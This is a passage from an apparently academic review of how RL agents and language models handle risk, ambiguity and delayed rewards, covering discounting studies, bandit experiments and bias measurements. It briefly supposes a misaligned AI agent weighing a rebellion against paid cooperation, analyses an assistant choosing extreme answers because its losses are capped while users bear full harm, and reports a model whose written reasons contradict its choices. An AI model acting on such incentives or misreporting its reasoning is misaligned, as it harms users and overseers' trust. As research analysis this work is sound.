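Grau-Moya and colleagues also studied ambiguity, where an option's probabilities or payoffs are unknown. A gambler who knows the odds of a roulette wheel faces risk, while one who draws a marble from an urn without knowing what its colour is worth faces ambiguity.

They first trained 20 agents on red, white and green marbles worth −1, 0 and +1. The agents' value estimates were similar for familiar urns but differed for urns with unfamiliar colours, so the spread of the estimates could signal novelty. A top-level agent then learned to choose between urns from the average and spread of those estimates, without seeing the marbles. Its training included blue marbles, which the first 20 agents had never encountered and whose value varied between versions of the experiment.

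In the test, yellow marbles, which neither level had seen before, replaced the blue ones. Top-level agents trained with blue marbles worth −1 avoided urns with many yellow marbles, while those trained with blue marbles of positive value favoured them. In a grid world, agents similarly collected more marbles of a new colour if earlier unfamiliar marbles had been good, and fewer if they had been bad.

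The aversion here depends on what unfamiliar things were worth in training. The experimenters arranged this deliberately, but a training environment could produce the same caution unintentionally if most unfamiliar objects in it happened to be harmful. The agent would also need some way to recognise novelty, which the 20 agents supplied in this experiment.

### The threat of running out of resources

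An agent that must stop when its budget runs out has a reason to care about risk, even if its only objective is to maximise total reward. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, calculated optimal policies for such agents. Rewards add to the budget and losses reduce it. The threat of stopping early favours caution, but the agent also has a reason to gamble because it can't lose more than it has left.

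One example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's remaining goodwill. It can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme one. The last column shows the average reward when only one exchange remains and the budget is 10.

| Action | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
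| Extreme answer | +10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one exchange left, the assistant should give the extreme answer, because a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 10. With a small budget and many exchanges ahead, it should ask for detail, because it would get no later rewards if it lost the user. With a large enough budget, it should give the moderate answer, which has the highest average. An observer who saw only one of these situations might conclude that the assistant was reckless, timid or neutral, although its objective is the same in all three.

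These policies were calculated, so the study does not show that a learning agent would find them. Jarne Ornia and colleagues did test five language models on a similar choice. A silver coin always paid $1, and a golden coin won or lost $10 with equal chance. The player started with $1 and had to stop when the money ran out. Over three rounds, starting with the golden coin gives an expected final wealth of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with the silver one. Three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose the golden coin when told to take their time. They chose the silver coin when told to answer quickly or when the game lasted ten rounds. The other two models, which do not reason this way, always chose silver. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as a qualitative check, and it doesn't show whether training gave the models any lasting attitude to risk.

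The capped losses become a problem when someone else bears the rest. In the assistant example, the user or the company may suffer the full harm of a disastrous answer. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would not change the assistant's choice, because it can still lose only 10, but raising the reward for asking for detail from 1 to more than 9 would.

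## Language models choosing between money now and money later

The simulated bees and foragers collected their rewards, so an experimenter could compare each choice with what it earned. A language model that picks $1,000 today over $1,500 in a year receives neither sum. Researchers have still asked dozens of models such questions, using methods psychologists developed for people, and fitted discount curves to the answers. The results conflict. Some models appear more impatient than people and others more patient, and two have appeared to be either, depending on how the experimenters asked.

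### From a list of choices to a discount curve

Experimenters typically offer the model a sooner sum and a later one, labelled A and B, and ask it to reply with one letter. Language models choose their words partly at random, so experimenters ask each question many times and count how often the model picks the later sum. They also swap the order of the options, because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

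Suppose a model chooses between $1,000 now and a larger sum in 12 months. It picks the later sum 10 per cent of the time at $1,500, 50 per cent at $2,000 and 90 per cent at $2,500. The experimenter fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to these percentages and finds the sum at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. That sum is $2,000 here, so a dollar in 12 months has half the weight of a dollar now. If the curve for a 24-month delay crosses 50 per cent at $3,000, a dollar in 24 months has a third of the weight of a dollar now.

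Both weights lie on a hyperbola with k = 1/12 per month. An exponential curve that matched the 12-month answer would give a weight of 1/4 at 24 months, so the model would choose the later payment only once it reached $4,000. At 60 months, the model would switch at $6,000 under the hyperbola and at $32,000 under the exponential.

On the hyperbola, the smallest delayed payment the model accepts rises by the same $1,000 for each extra year, as with simple interest. Compound interest produces an exponential curve. A model that applied simple interest to every offer would therefore produce a perfect hyperbola without giving immediate rewards any special weight.

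### Hyperbolic curves in GPT-4 and GPT-4o

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024), an early test of this kind, found strong impatience. The researchers gave nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of 1 month to 50 years and a smaller sum immediately, and asked each model every question 100 times. To pass an initial check that its answers made basic sense, a model had to value the $1,000 less as the delay grew and prefer some money to none. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini Pro passed. Four of the other six preferred $0 now to some positive sum later.

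All three models that passed discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment with a similar design. A hyperbola fitted the two GPT-4 models almost perfectly (R² of 0.99 and 0.97) and Gemini Pro much less well (0.57). Ross and colleagues fitted only a hyperbola, so these figures do not show that it fits better than an exponential. The models are now several generations old.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared how well hyperbolic and exponential discount curves fit language models' choices. They had models choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after 1 to 60 months, then used a logistic fit to find each model's indifference points. The hyperbolic curve fit the points for OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while the exponential curve fit them poorly. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, tended to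 have better hyperbolic fits and worse exponential fits. They excluded models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so this trend describes only the remaining models.

Averaging over several exponential discounters is unlikely to explain the curve here, although it can produce one like a hyperbola. If a model's γ varied at random from one answer to the next, the 50 per cent point would follow the median γ at every delay, and the curve would remain exponential. The simple-interest explanation is harder to dismiss because it predicts exactly the curve that GPT-4o produced.

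Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the trend that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the discount curve alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the weight also depends on how steep the curve is. A hyperbola with k = 0.5 per month gives a reward five years away about 3 per cent of its full weight, while an exponential that loses 2 per cent a month gives it 30 per cent.

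### Two models that were both patient and impatient

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire by the psychologist Kris Kirby, which has 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum days or months later. One choice is between $31 today and $85 in 7 days. Anyone indifferent between these has a discount rate k of (85/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.25 per day, so taking the $31 implies a higher k and waiting implies a lower one. The respondent's score is the k that agrees with the most answers.

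They then searched for each model's switching points directly. They kept each question's immediate sum and delay but varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model's answer changed. The table compares the two methods for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models from Alibaba with about 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Respondent | k per day, questionnaire | Median k per day, search | Questions on which the search found a switch |
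|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.018 | 26 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.057 | 8 of 27 |
| Human controls (1999) | 0.013 | Not tested | Not tested |

A person with k = 0.013 values $100 in 30 days at about $72 today, while Qwen3-4B's questionnaire score implies a value of about $93. Versions of Claude and Gemini scored 0.0016, the same as Qwen3-8B. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that models discount three to eight times less steeply than people. The figure of three comes from telling Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin user. Without that role, Qwen3-4B discounted about five times less steeply than people, and Qwen3-8B about eight times.

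With the search, both medians are above the human figure, which reverses the comparison. But the 8B median covers only the eight questions on which the search found a switch, and the human participants did not take this version of the test. The k implied by Qwen3-4B's switches also varied widely between questions, reaching 0.657. If the model had a single k, the two methods should have agreed.

Written reasoning, where the model explains its choice before answering, affected the two models differently. When Qwen3-4B reasoned, the search found a switch on only 10 questions, down from 26, because the model often took the immediate money however large the later sum was. For example, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. For Qwen3-8B, the number of questions with a switch rose from 8 to 12, and the median k fell slightly, to 0.046. The patience that Rios-Sialer and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B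 appeared only when the model reasoned while playing a heroin user. It then chose the later sum on 22 of the 27 original questions, with explanations about recovery and self-control. Two models from one family are too few to link the difference to model size.

The written reasons did not always match the answers. When given the role of a heroin user, Qwen3-4B gave reasons for taking $14 today but chose the later sum. On another question, it chose the immediate money when the later sum was $924 and the later sum when it was $925, but it gave almost the same reasons for taking the immediate money both times.

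### Telling a model to be patient

If one sentence in the prompt can make a model patient, its answers without that sentence may reveal little about a lasting preference. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 12 models and a list of eight choices. The later option was always 20 cents in 4 weeks. The sooner option, paid in 1 week, fell from 20 cents to 13 in one-cent steps. Each model gave the number of the question at which it first switched to waiting, and the experimenters converted that number into a discount factor for the three extra weeks.

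They repeated the list after telling the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented. The largest possible difference between the two discount factors was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close to it. These two also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster, but no model's answers changed much with the country it was told to live in.

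Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented. Mazyaki and colleagues attribute this to a misunderstanding of the instruction. The answer format may also have contributed. A higher question number indicates less patience, so a model that associated "future" with later questions would choose a higher number and appear less patient. Asking for each of the eight choices separately would test this.

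The list is also too coarse to distinguish between ordinary discount rates. Waiting for 20 cents in four weeks instead of taking 19 cents in one week yields about 5 per cent in three weeks, or more than 140 per cent a year with compounding. Models that discounted at 3 per cent and 100 per cent a year would therefore switch at the same question. Because the list uses only one pair of delays, the answers cannot show whether a model's discounting is hyperbolic or exponential.

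### How the designs could produce opposite results

The four studies varied different sums over very different delays.

| Study | Sooner sum | Later sum | Delay of the later sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Up to $1,000, immediately | $1,000 | 1 month to 50 years |
| Mazeika and colleagues | $1,000, immediately | $500 to $30,000 | 1 to 60 months |
| Mazyaki and colleagues | 13 to 20 cents, in 1 week | 20 cents | 4 weeks |
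| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, questionnaire | Tens of dollars, immediately | Somewhat larger sums | Days to months |

The same respondent can look patient in one study and impatient in another because the studies used different ranges of delays. A model that discounts exponentially and demands 60 per cent more for each year of waiting values $1,000 in 30 days at $962, while a person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.013 per day values it at $719. For $1,000 in ten years, the model's value is $9 and the person's is $21. The model would therefore look more patient than the person in a test with short delays, but could look less patient in one with delays of up to several decades. GPT-4's answers fitted a hyperbola, so this mechanism probably doesn't explain its impatience.

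The human benchmarks differ too. Ross and colleagues compared models with people choosing about $1,000, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues with people choosing about tens of dollars. People usually discount large sums less steeply, so a model that ignored the size of the sum could discount more or less steeply than people, depending on the benchmark. Units also matter when comparing values of k, since 0.013 per day is about 0.4 per month.

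The studies also tested different models, and newer models may be more patient. But changing only the method raised the estimated k about sevenfold for Qwen3-4B and about 36-fold for Qwen3-8B, in both cases from below the human figure to above it. A difference between studies that used different methods is therefore weak evidence that models changed between generations.

### An investment that arrives after the deadline

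Discount curves describe how much a model values a delay, but a model could also overlook that a payment comes too late to be useful. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested 30 models for this with 960 investment questions each. The choice was between $20,000 in 6 months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in 10 years. Most questions also gave a time horizon, the date at which the outcome would count. With a horizon of 1, 2 or 5 years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so they called a model coherent if it chose the $20,000.

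The table shows how often four of the models chose the 10-year option. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the main subject of the study, is a later version of Qwen3-4B that answers without reasoning first.

| Time horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
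| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |
| None stated | 96% | 99% | 94% | 88% |

The main model's rates of 47 to 53 per cent come almost entirely from the order of the options rather than from indecision. With horizons of 1 to 5 years, it mostly picked whichever option came first, and made the same choice in both orders at most 6 per cent of the time. The size of the later reward made almost no difference. Qwen3-4B's error was more systematic. It chose the 10-year option more often as the horizon lengthened, even though that reward would still arrive too late.

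Several frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were 95 to 100 per cent coherent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models reached this score by applying a simple cut-off, choosing the $20,000 for any horizon under 10 years, rather than by reasoning about delivery. However, the larger sum always arrived after exactly 10 years, so a model that reasoned correctly about delivery would make the same choices. Moving the delivery date to 3 years would distinguish the two explanations, because with a 5-year horizon a model that compared dates should wait for the larger sum, while one that used a fixed 10-year cut-off should still take the $20,000.

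Questions without a horizon come closer to testing patience, but the order of the options can still produce a false preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the 10-year option 94 per cent of the time when that option was listed second and 17 per cent when it was listed first. The average across both orders, 55 per cent, hides this effect. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the long-term option at least 92 per cent of the time in either order.

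These choices also test whether the questionnaire predicts choices between larger sums. Under hyperbolic discounting, an agent with a k above about 0.0015 per day prefers $20,000 in 6 months to $100,000 in 10 years. Qwen3-4B's k on the questionnaire was 0.0025, yet it chose the $100,000 in 97 per cent of the questions that offered it without a horizon. The model might discount large sums less steeply, as people do, but the questionnaire still failed to predict these choices.

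The main model's internal activity grouped time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries, so its difficulty with deadlines was not due to missing information. Its choice between the short-term and long-term options became readable in that activity just before the reply began. Steering, which adds a suitable pattern to this activity, multiplied the relative odds of a long-term completion by about 3.4 in a separate set of questions, though stronger steering reduced the quality of the text. Steering can shift the model's choices without retraining, but it cannot show which part of training produced them.

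### Offering the same pair at two distances

A reversal test could distinguish hyperbolic discounting from the simple-interest rule described earlier. The experimenter would ask the model to choose between $1,000 now and $1,100 in 1 month and, in a separate conversation, between $1,000 in 12 months and $1,100 in 13 months.

A model with a hyperbolic k of 0.2 per month values $1,100 in a month at $917, so it takes $1,000 now instead. When the same sums are due in 12 and 13 months, it values them at $294 and $306, so it waits for the $1,100. A model that required 20 per cent simple interest for the month between the two dates would wait only for $1,200 or more, so it would take the $1,000 in both cases. The two models would give identical answers to questions in which one sum was always available immediately. None of the four designs includes this comparison, so whether GPT-4o reverses its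 preferences remains open.

The stricter test, which gives an agent the chance to abandon its own plan, is hard to run as a questionnaire. The experimenter can write that a year has passed, but the model's earlier answer is still in the conversation, and the model may repeat it for consistency. In a new conversation, the model has no record of a plan. A better test would be a long task in which rewards become available at different steps and the model can change its plan along the way.

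### What a stated choice is evidence of

Most of these questions don't state an objective, so preferring $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year is not a mistake in itself. Some answers are mistakes under almost any objective, and these are better evidence of a defect than a high discount rate (k). Examples include preferring $0 now to a positive sum later and choosing an investment that pays out too late to count. In the heroin-user role, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately.

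Interest and inflation justify some discounting, because money received now can earn a return and buys more than the same sum later, but they cannot justify discount rates as high as those in these studies. Even at the lowest questionnaire score, 0.0016 per day, $100 today is worth as much as about $126 in 160 days, while a savings account paying 5 per cent a year would turn the $100 into about $102. A person who urgently needed cash might still accept such a rate, and the questions usually don't specify whose money it is.

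The models' training data also includes a great deal about how people answer these questions. Ross and colleagues changed the wording of the original experiments but could not rule out that the models had memorised them. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked the models to explain their answers, one DeepSeek model described its choice as based on common human decision-making and not on a preference of its own. This explanation may be as unreliable as Qwen3-4B's written reasons, but it is a plausible account of how a model trained on human text could produce a discount curve that looks human. Offering unfamiliar rewards, such as computing time for a task the model has to finish, would make it harder for the model to copy a known answer.

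The objection that these choices are hypothetical is stronger for models than for people. People can imagine spending the money, and researchers can compare their answers with what they do when the payment is real. Training does not normally reward a language model with dollars, so there may be no real behaviour for its answers to predict. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a model would do what it says.

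Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence that stated preferences carry over to other kinds of answers. They first used models' choices between pairs of outcomes to estimate how much the models valued each one, then asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's valuations of general outcomes also changed little with the language or wording of the question. These results suggest that such answers are not all noise. But the open questions were also hypothetical, and a model with stable valuations of general outcomes may not have a stable discount rate for money.

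Finding a stable discount rate in a language model would not show that reinforcement learning (RL) had produced it, because developers first train these models on large amounts of text and then fine-tune them in several stages, of which RL is often only one. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, the two models that responded best to instructions about time, were both trained with RL for reasoning, but they differed from the other models in many other ways. The Qwen3 variants provide a closer comparison because they are the same size. The original 4B model's choices changed gradually with the time horizon, while those of the later non-reasoning version jumped between a few fixed patterns. This suggests that later stages of training can change how a model treats delay, but the versions differ in more than their RL. Isolating the effect of RL would require asking one model the same questions immediately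 before and after RL fine-tuning, and comparing it with a control version that had the same amount of further training without RL.

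## Language models before and after reinforcement learning on decision tasks

Every choice a language model makes in a bandit task can earn a reward, unlike its answers to a questionnaire about money, so researchers can train the model on those rewards and compare it with the version they started from. The results are mixed. RL made one small model copy less and explore more, but made other models quicker to give up on good options. Some human-like biases also appear in models that have never trained on decision tasks. The pattern of these biases seems to depend mostly on pretraining, the initial training to predict the next word in large amounts of text.

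### Greediness and copying in Gemma 2

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on bandit tasks written as text. The prompt describes a room with several coloured buttons, each with its own unknown average payoff, and lists earlier presses and their rewards. The model's goal is to earn as much as it can in 50 presses. It writes brief reasoning and then names its next button.

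With 10 buttons, the 2B model tried 40 per cent of them on average, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65 per cent. The models tried almost no new buttons after the first ten presses because they kept returning to the best one they had found, a failure that Schmied and colleagues call greediness. Without written reasoning, all three models tried only about 25 per cent. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried 45 per cent.

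Leaving buttons untried is not always a mistake, because trying all 20 would use up 40 per cent of the presses. Performance is usually measured by regret, the average reward that an agent gives up by not always choosing the best option. In the 20-button task, the 9B and 27B models had less regret after 50 presses than upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard exploration algorithm used as the benchmark. The researchers attribute this to the short run, which ended before UCB could make up for the reward it lost while exploring. With fewer buttons, 50 presses are enough to make up for that loss.

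The labels on the options also affected exploration. When numbers replaced the coloured buttons, the 27B model tried almost 90 per cent of 10 options, although the payoffs worked the same way. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that labels that hint at an option's value make language models explore less, which helps when the hint is right but severely harms performance when it is wrong. Models also explored much more when rewards were negative than when equivalent rewards were positive. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff doesn't change which option is best, so this is a bias under any objective that counts total reward. Austin and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining what scale of reward to expect.

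The smallest Gemma model had the more basic problem of tending to repeat whichever button it had seen most often. Schmied and colleagues built histories of random button presses, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and calculated how likely the model was to choose each button next. The 2B model chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, even though another button in the history had paid better. The 27B model did so only 14 per cent of the time, but it was greedy instead.

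The researchers call this frequency bias and think it comes from supervised pretraining, because agents that learn by imitating demonstrations often copy their own previous actions. Their experiment can't confirm this because all the Gemma models had already been instruction-tuned (trained further on example requests and good answers), and the bias could have come from either stage.

### Correct calculations followed by greedy choices

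A model might explore too little because it doesn't know how to explore well. To check this, Schmied and colleagues asked the 27B model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the value of each button and act on the result. UCB gives each button the value

average reward + √(2 · ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of times the agent has pressed that button. After 11 presses, the second term adds 2.19 to a button pressed once and 0.83 to one pressed seven times. An untried button has an infinite value, so UCB tries every button once before it repeats any.

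The researchers counted the model's reasoning as correct if the values it calculated ranked the right button highest, which happened in 87 per cent of cases. Even then, the model often pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper reports these greedy choices as 64 per cent of the cases with correct reasoning in its introduction, but 58 per cent in its results. The 58 per cent is probably a share of all presses, because it comes from a table whose entries for correct reasoning add up to 87 per cent. If so, the model chose greedily in about 67 per cent of the cases with correct reasoning, close to the introduction's figure. The same table gives only 21 per cent for presses that followed UCB after correct reasoning.

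Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap, but what they measured is narrower than that. They counted a choice as greedy only if it differed from UCB's. Once the model had tried every button, the tried button with the highest value also had the highest value overall, so choosing it counted as following UCB. All the greedy choices therefore came while some buttons were still untried.

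In the example the paper prints, the model had pressed only two buttons. It wrote that the others had infinite values, then stated that green had the highest value, at 1.47, and pressed green. At least in this case, the model made its mistake in the final comparison of its written reasoning, rather than identifying the right action and failing to take it.

Another test supports the view that the difficulty lies in trying new options. When the researchers made the models press every button once at the start, the 27B model's regret was close to UCB's. The model could use information about the buttons but did not collect enough of it on its own.

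### Fine-tuning on the rewards

Schmied and colleagues then used RL to fine-tune the 2B and 9B models on the models' own reasoning and choices.

1. The model plays 16 bandit tasks of 50 presses each. At every press, it writes up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), ending with its choice.
2. A program extracts the choice and returns the button's reward. If it finds no valid choice, it presses a button at random and gives the model a penalty of 5.
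3. For each press, the algorithm adds up the rewards from that point to the end of the task and compares the total with a baseline.
4. If the total is above the baseline, the algorithm makes the whole response more likely, including the reasoning. If it is below, the response becomes less likely. The algorithm limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting far from its original version.

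The tasks came from a pool of 512, so that the model could not memorise which buttons gave high rewards. Training lasted 30,000 updates. The total in step 3 includes later rewards, so a press that reveals a good button gets credit for the rewards that button gives afterwards.

Regret fell for both models. The table shows what else changed in the 2B model. The frequency test here uses histories with up to ten repetitions, where the bias was weaker at the start. The researchers trained the model separately for tic-tac-toe, in which a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

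| Measure for the 2B model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 10 buttons tried | 40% | About 52% |
| Frequency test: most frequent button | 70% | 35% |
| Frequency test: best-paying button so far | About 22% | About 30% |
| Frequency test: any other button | 8% | 35% |
| Tic-tac-toe, average score against a random player | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Tic-tac-toe, average score against a strong search program | −0.95 | 0 |

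RL reduced the copying but did not remove it. After many repetitions, the fine-tuned model still chose the most frequent button too often. It also left nearly half the buttons untried. The share of buttons tried fell during the first 10,000 updates and rose only later, so in a shorter training run, RL would have appeared to make the model greedier.

The improvement depended on written reasoning. Without it, the fine-tuned 2B model barely matched the original model with reasoning. Doubling the token limit to 512 made the 2B model perform as well as the fine-tuned 9B model.

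Changing the reward helped more with exploration. When the researchers added 1 to the reward each time the model tried a new button, the share of buttons tried rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and regret moved closer to UCB's. The designers built this extra exploration into the reward. Supervised training on demonstrations of UCB, with no RL, matched UCB's regret. Payoffs alone were therefore less effective than direct instruction at teaching the model to explore.

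### Lower regret with less exploration

Greediness can also grow while performance improves. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained two instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on bandit tasks with five options and 50 choices. The prompt gave the number of tries and the average reward for each option instead of a list of past choices. One group of models learned from demonstrations of UCB, and the others learned through RL with one of three rewards:

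- the payoff itself;
- the chosen option's true average, rescaled so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1;
- a reward of 1 for making the same choice as UCB, and 0 otherwise.

Training lowered regret to about the level of standard algorithms, even on tasks six times as long as the training tasks. But the trained models were more likely than the originals to abandon a good option early, after a few poor results. This resembles the hot-stove effect, which leads simulated bees to avoid flowers with variable rewards.

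The third reward is the most informative because it was given for copying UCB, an algorithm that keeps exploring, and the models still became greedier than UCB. One possible reason is that UCB usually chooses the option that looks best. If it did so on 45 of 50 choices, a model that never explored could still collect 90 per cent of the reward. The models therefore acquired their greediness in training, although the reward was for imitating UCB. But they often achieved a higher average payoff than UCB, so their greediness is a bias only for a user who cares about longer runs or about avoiding the worst outcomes.

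These results may be compatible with those for Gemma because the two studies measured different things. Schmied and colleagues counted the options that a model tried at least once, while Chen and colleagues looked at whether it gave up on options too soon. Suppose an agent tries two options once each and then stays with the one that gave the higher reward. If their true average rewards are 1 unit apart and the rewards from each vary with a standard deviation of 1, the agent settles on the worse option about 24 per cent of the time, despite having tried both. RL could therefore increase the number of options a model tries and also make it commit to one too early.

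The starting points also differed, since the 2B Gemma model had a strong copying habit for RL to correct, while a summary of averages leaves a model little to copy. Chen and colleagues also applied a discount factor between choices in their RL training. A factor well below 1 would by itself encourage greediness, because exploration gives up reward now for more reward later. Varying the factor would show how much of the payoff-trained models' greediness came from discounting.

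### Base models and their tuned versions

Neither bandit study tested base models, which have had only pretraining. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared several base models with versions trained further. Some of these had only instruction tuning, and another also had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kind of responses people prefer.

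One of their tests measures the certainty effect, people's tendency to accept a lower average payoff for a sure thing. The model first chooses between a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. It then chooses between an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The $4,000 option has the higher average payoff both times, but many people switch to the $3,000 when it becomes certain. The bias score is the increase in the share of $3,000 choices from the first choice to the second, so 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch.

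Another test measures belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. The score in the table is how much more often a model rejects invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions than invalid arguments with believable ones.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Certainty effect | Belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|
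| GPT-3 DaVinci | None | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instruction tuning and RLHF | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| T5 | None | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Every tuned model scored higher than its base model on both tests, although the difference in the certainty effect between T5 and Flan-T5 was not significant. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning and RLHF can each introduce or amplify biases. The evidence on RLHF is weaker because it rests on a comparison of DaVinci-002 with DaVinci-003, and OpenAI has not published exactly how their training differed. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. Adding one unrelated example question before the test reduced DaVinci-003's certainty effect from 0.67 to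 0.43.

A base model's low bias score doesn't prove that pretraining left it unbiased. In a further test on choices between products, the original DaVinci nearly always picked the last option, whatever it was. A model that ignores the content of a question can't show a human-like bias in its answer. When the prompt included a few example questions, base Mistral's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral Instruct's score without examples. Base Mistral may already have had the bias but shown it only once it could follow the format. The other base models still scored low with examples, so this doesn't explain every low score.

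Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether pretraining or finetuning has more influence on a model's biases. They fine-tuned both OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and other chance details, for 12 models in total. They then scored every model on 32 biases to see whether scores were more alike among models with the same instruction data, which would point to finetuning, or among models with the same base, which would point to pretraining.

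The models grouped more by base model than by instruction data. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders, was 0.104 for grouping by base model and 0.028 for grouping by instruction data. A score of 0.104 is still low, so models with the same base differed a good deal. The result held for Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

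The study also qualifies the earlier finding that tuning makes models more biased in a human direction. OLMo's certainty effect went from 0.00 to −0.13 after its original instruction tuning, a slight shift away from the sure option, while T5's rose. When the researchers swapped the data, most models kept the direction typical of their base. The two studies can be reconciled if tuning makes a bias visible while the base model largely determines its direction.

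OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in the text they learned from, so "pretraining" here covers several differences. The swap also involved only supervised instruction tuning. Nobody has used this method to show that biases survive RL in the same way, which would require giving different base models the same RL training.

How closely a model resembles people also depends on the kind of decision. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compared how well human choices are predicted by base models and by "aligned" versions, which are further trained to be useful assistants. On 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games such as bargaining, the base model did better in 9.7 times as many comparisons as the aligned one. The aligned model did better in 4.1 times as many comparisons as the base model in one-shot games, and 2.2 times as many in simple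 lotteries.

The paper's explanation is that alignment moves predictions towards the theoretically rational choice, which describes people better in simple, one-off choices. This fits poorly with the certainty effect results, in which tuning moved most models away from the option with the higher average payoff. Tuned models could predict people well in lotteries either because they follow the theory or because they share human departures from it. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by looking only at lotteries in which most people reject the option with the higher average payoff.

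### Rewarding accurate predictions of human choices

A language model can learn about human biases through reinforcement learning without acquiring them. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to predict how people choose between gambles. A typical problem offers $27 for certain or a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of $25 and a 10 per cent chance of $92. The model writes its reasoning and then predicts what percentage of people chose each option.

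The main reward is 1 minus the difference between the predicted and actual shares. If 71 per cent of people chose the gamble, a prediction of 60 per cent earns 0.89. For each problem, the model writes 12 answers, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers used 13,102 problems for training and another 1,462 for testing.

The RL-trained model's predictions were typically off by about 12 percentage points. Its error was not statistically different from that of a model trained on the same data with supervised learning, but the RL-trained model also wrote explanations. These mentioned psychological factors and cognitive biases more often after training than before.

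The model is trained to predict which gamble people will choose, not to choose one itself. It can learn that most people prefer a sure gain and still choose the option with the higher average value when the choice is its own. Zhu and colleagues also trained a model on artificial data from a chooser that always maximised average value, and its explanations changed to match, so the pattern in the explanations came from the data used to set the reward. Asking the model to make its own choices between the same gambles before and after training would show whether learning to predict people also changes how it chooses.

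### Risk aversion taught from a written description

Developers can also deliberately change a model's own choices. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to be risk-averse as a possible safety measure. A misaligned AI agent that disliked risk might accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating instead of attempting a rebellion that could fail.

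Their target was constant absolute risk aversion, under which an agent values a gain of x dollars at

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

With this curved utility function, a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38 to the agent, although its average payout is $50. The agent should still accept good bets, such as a 75 per cent chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5.

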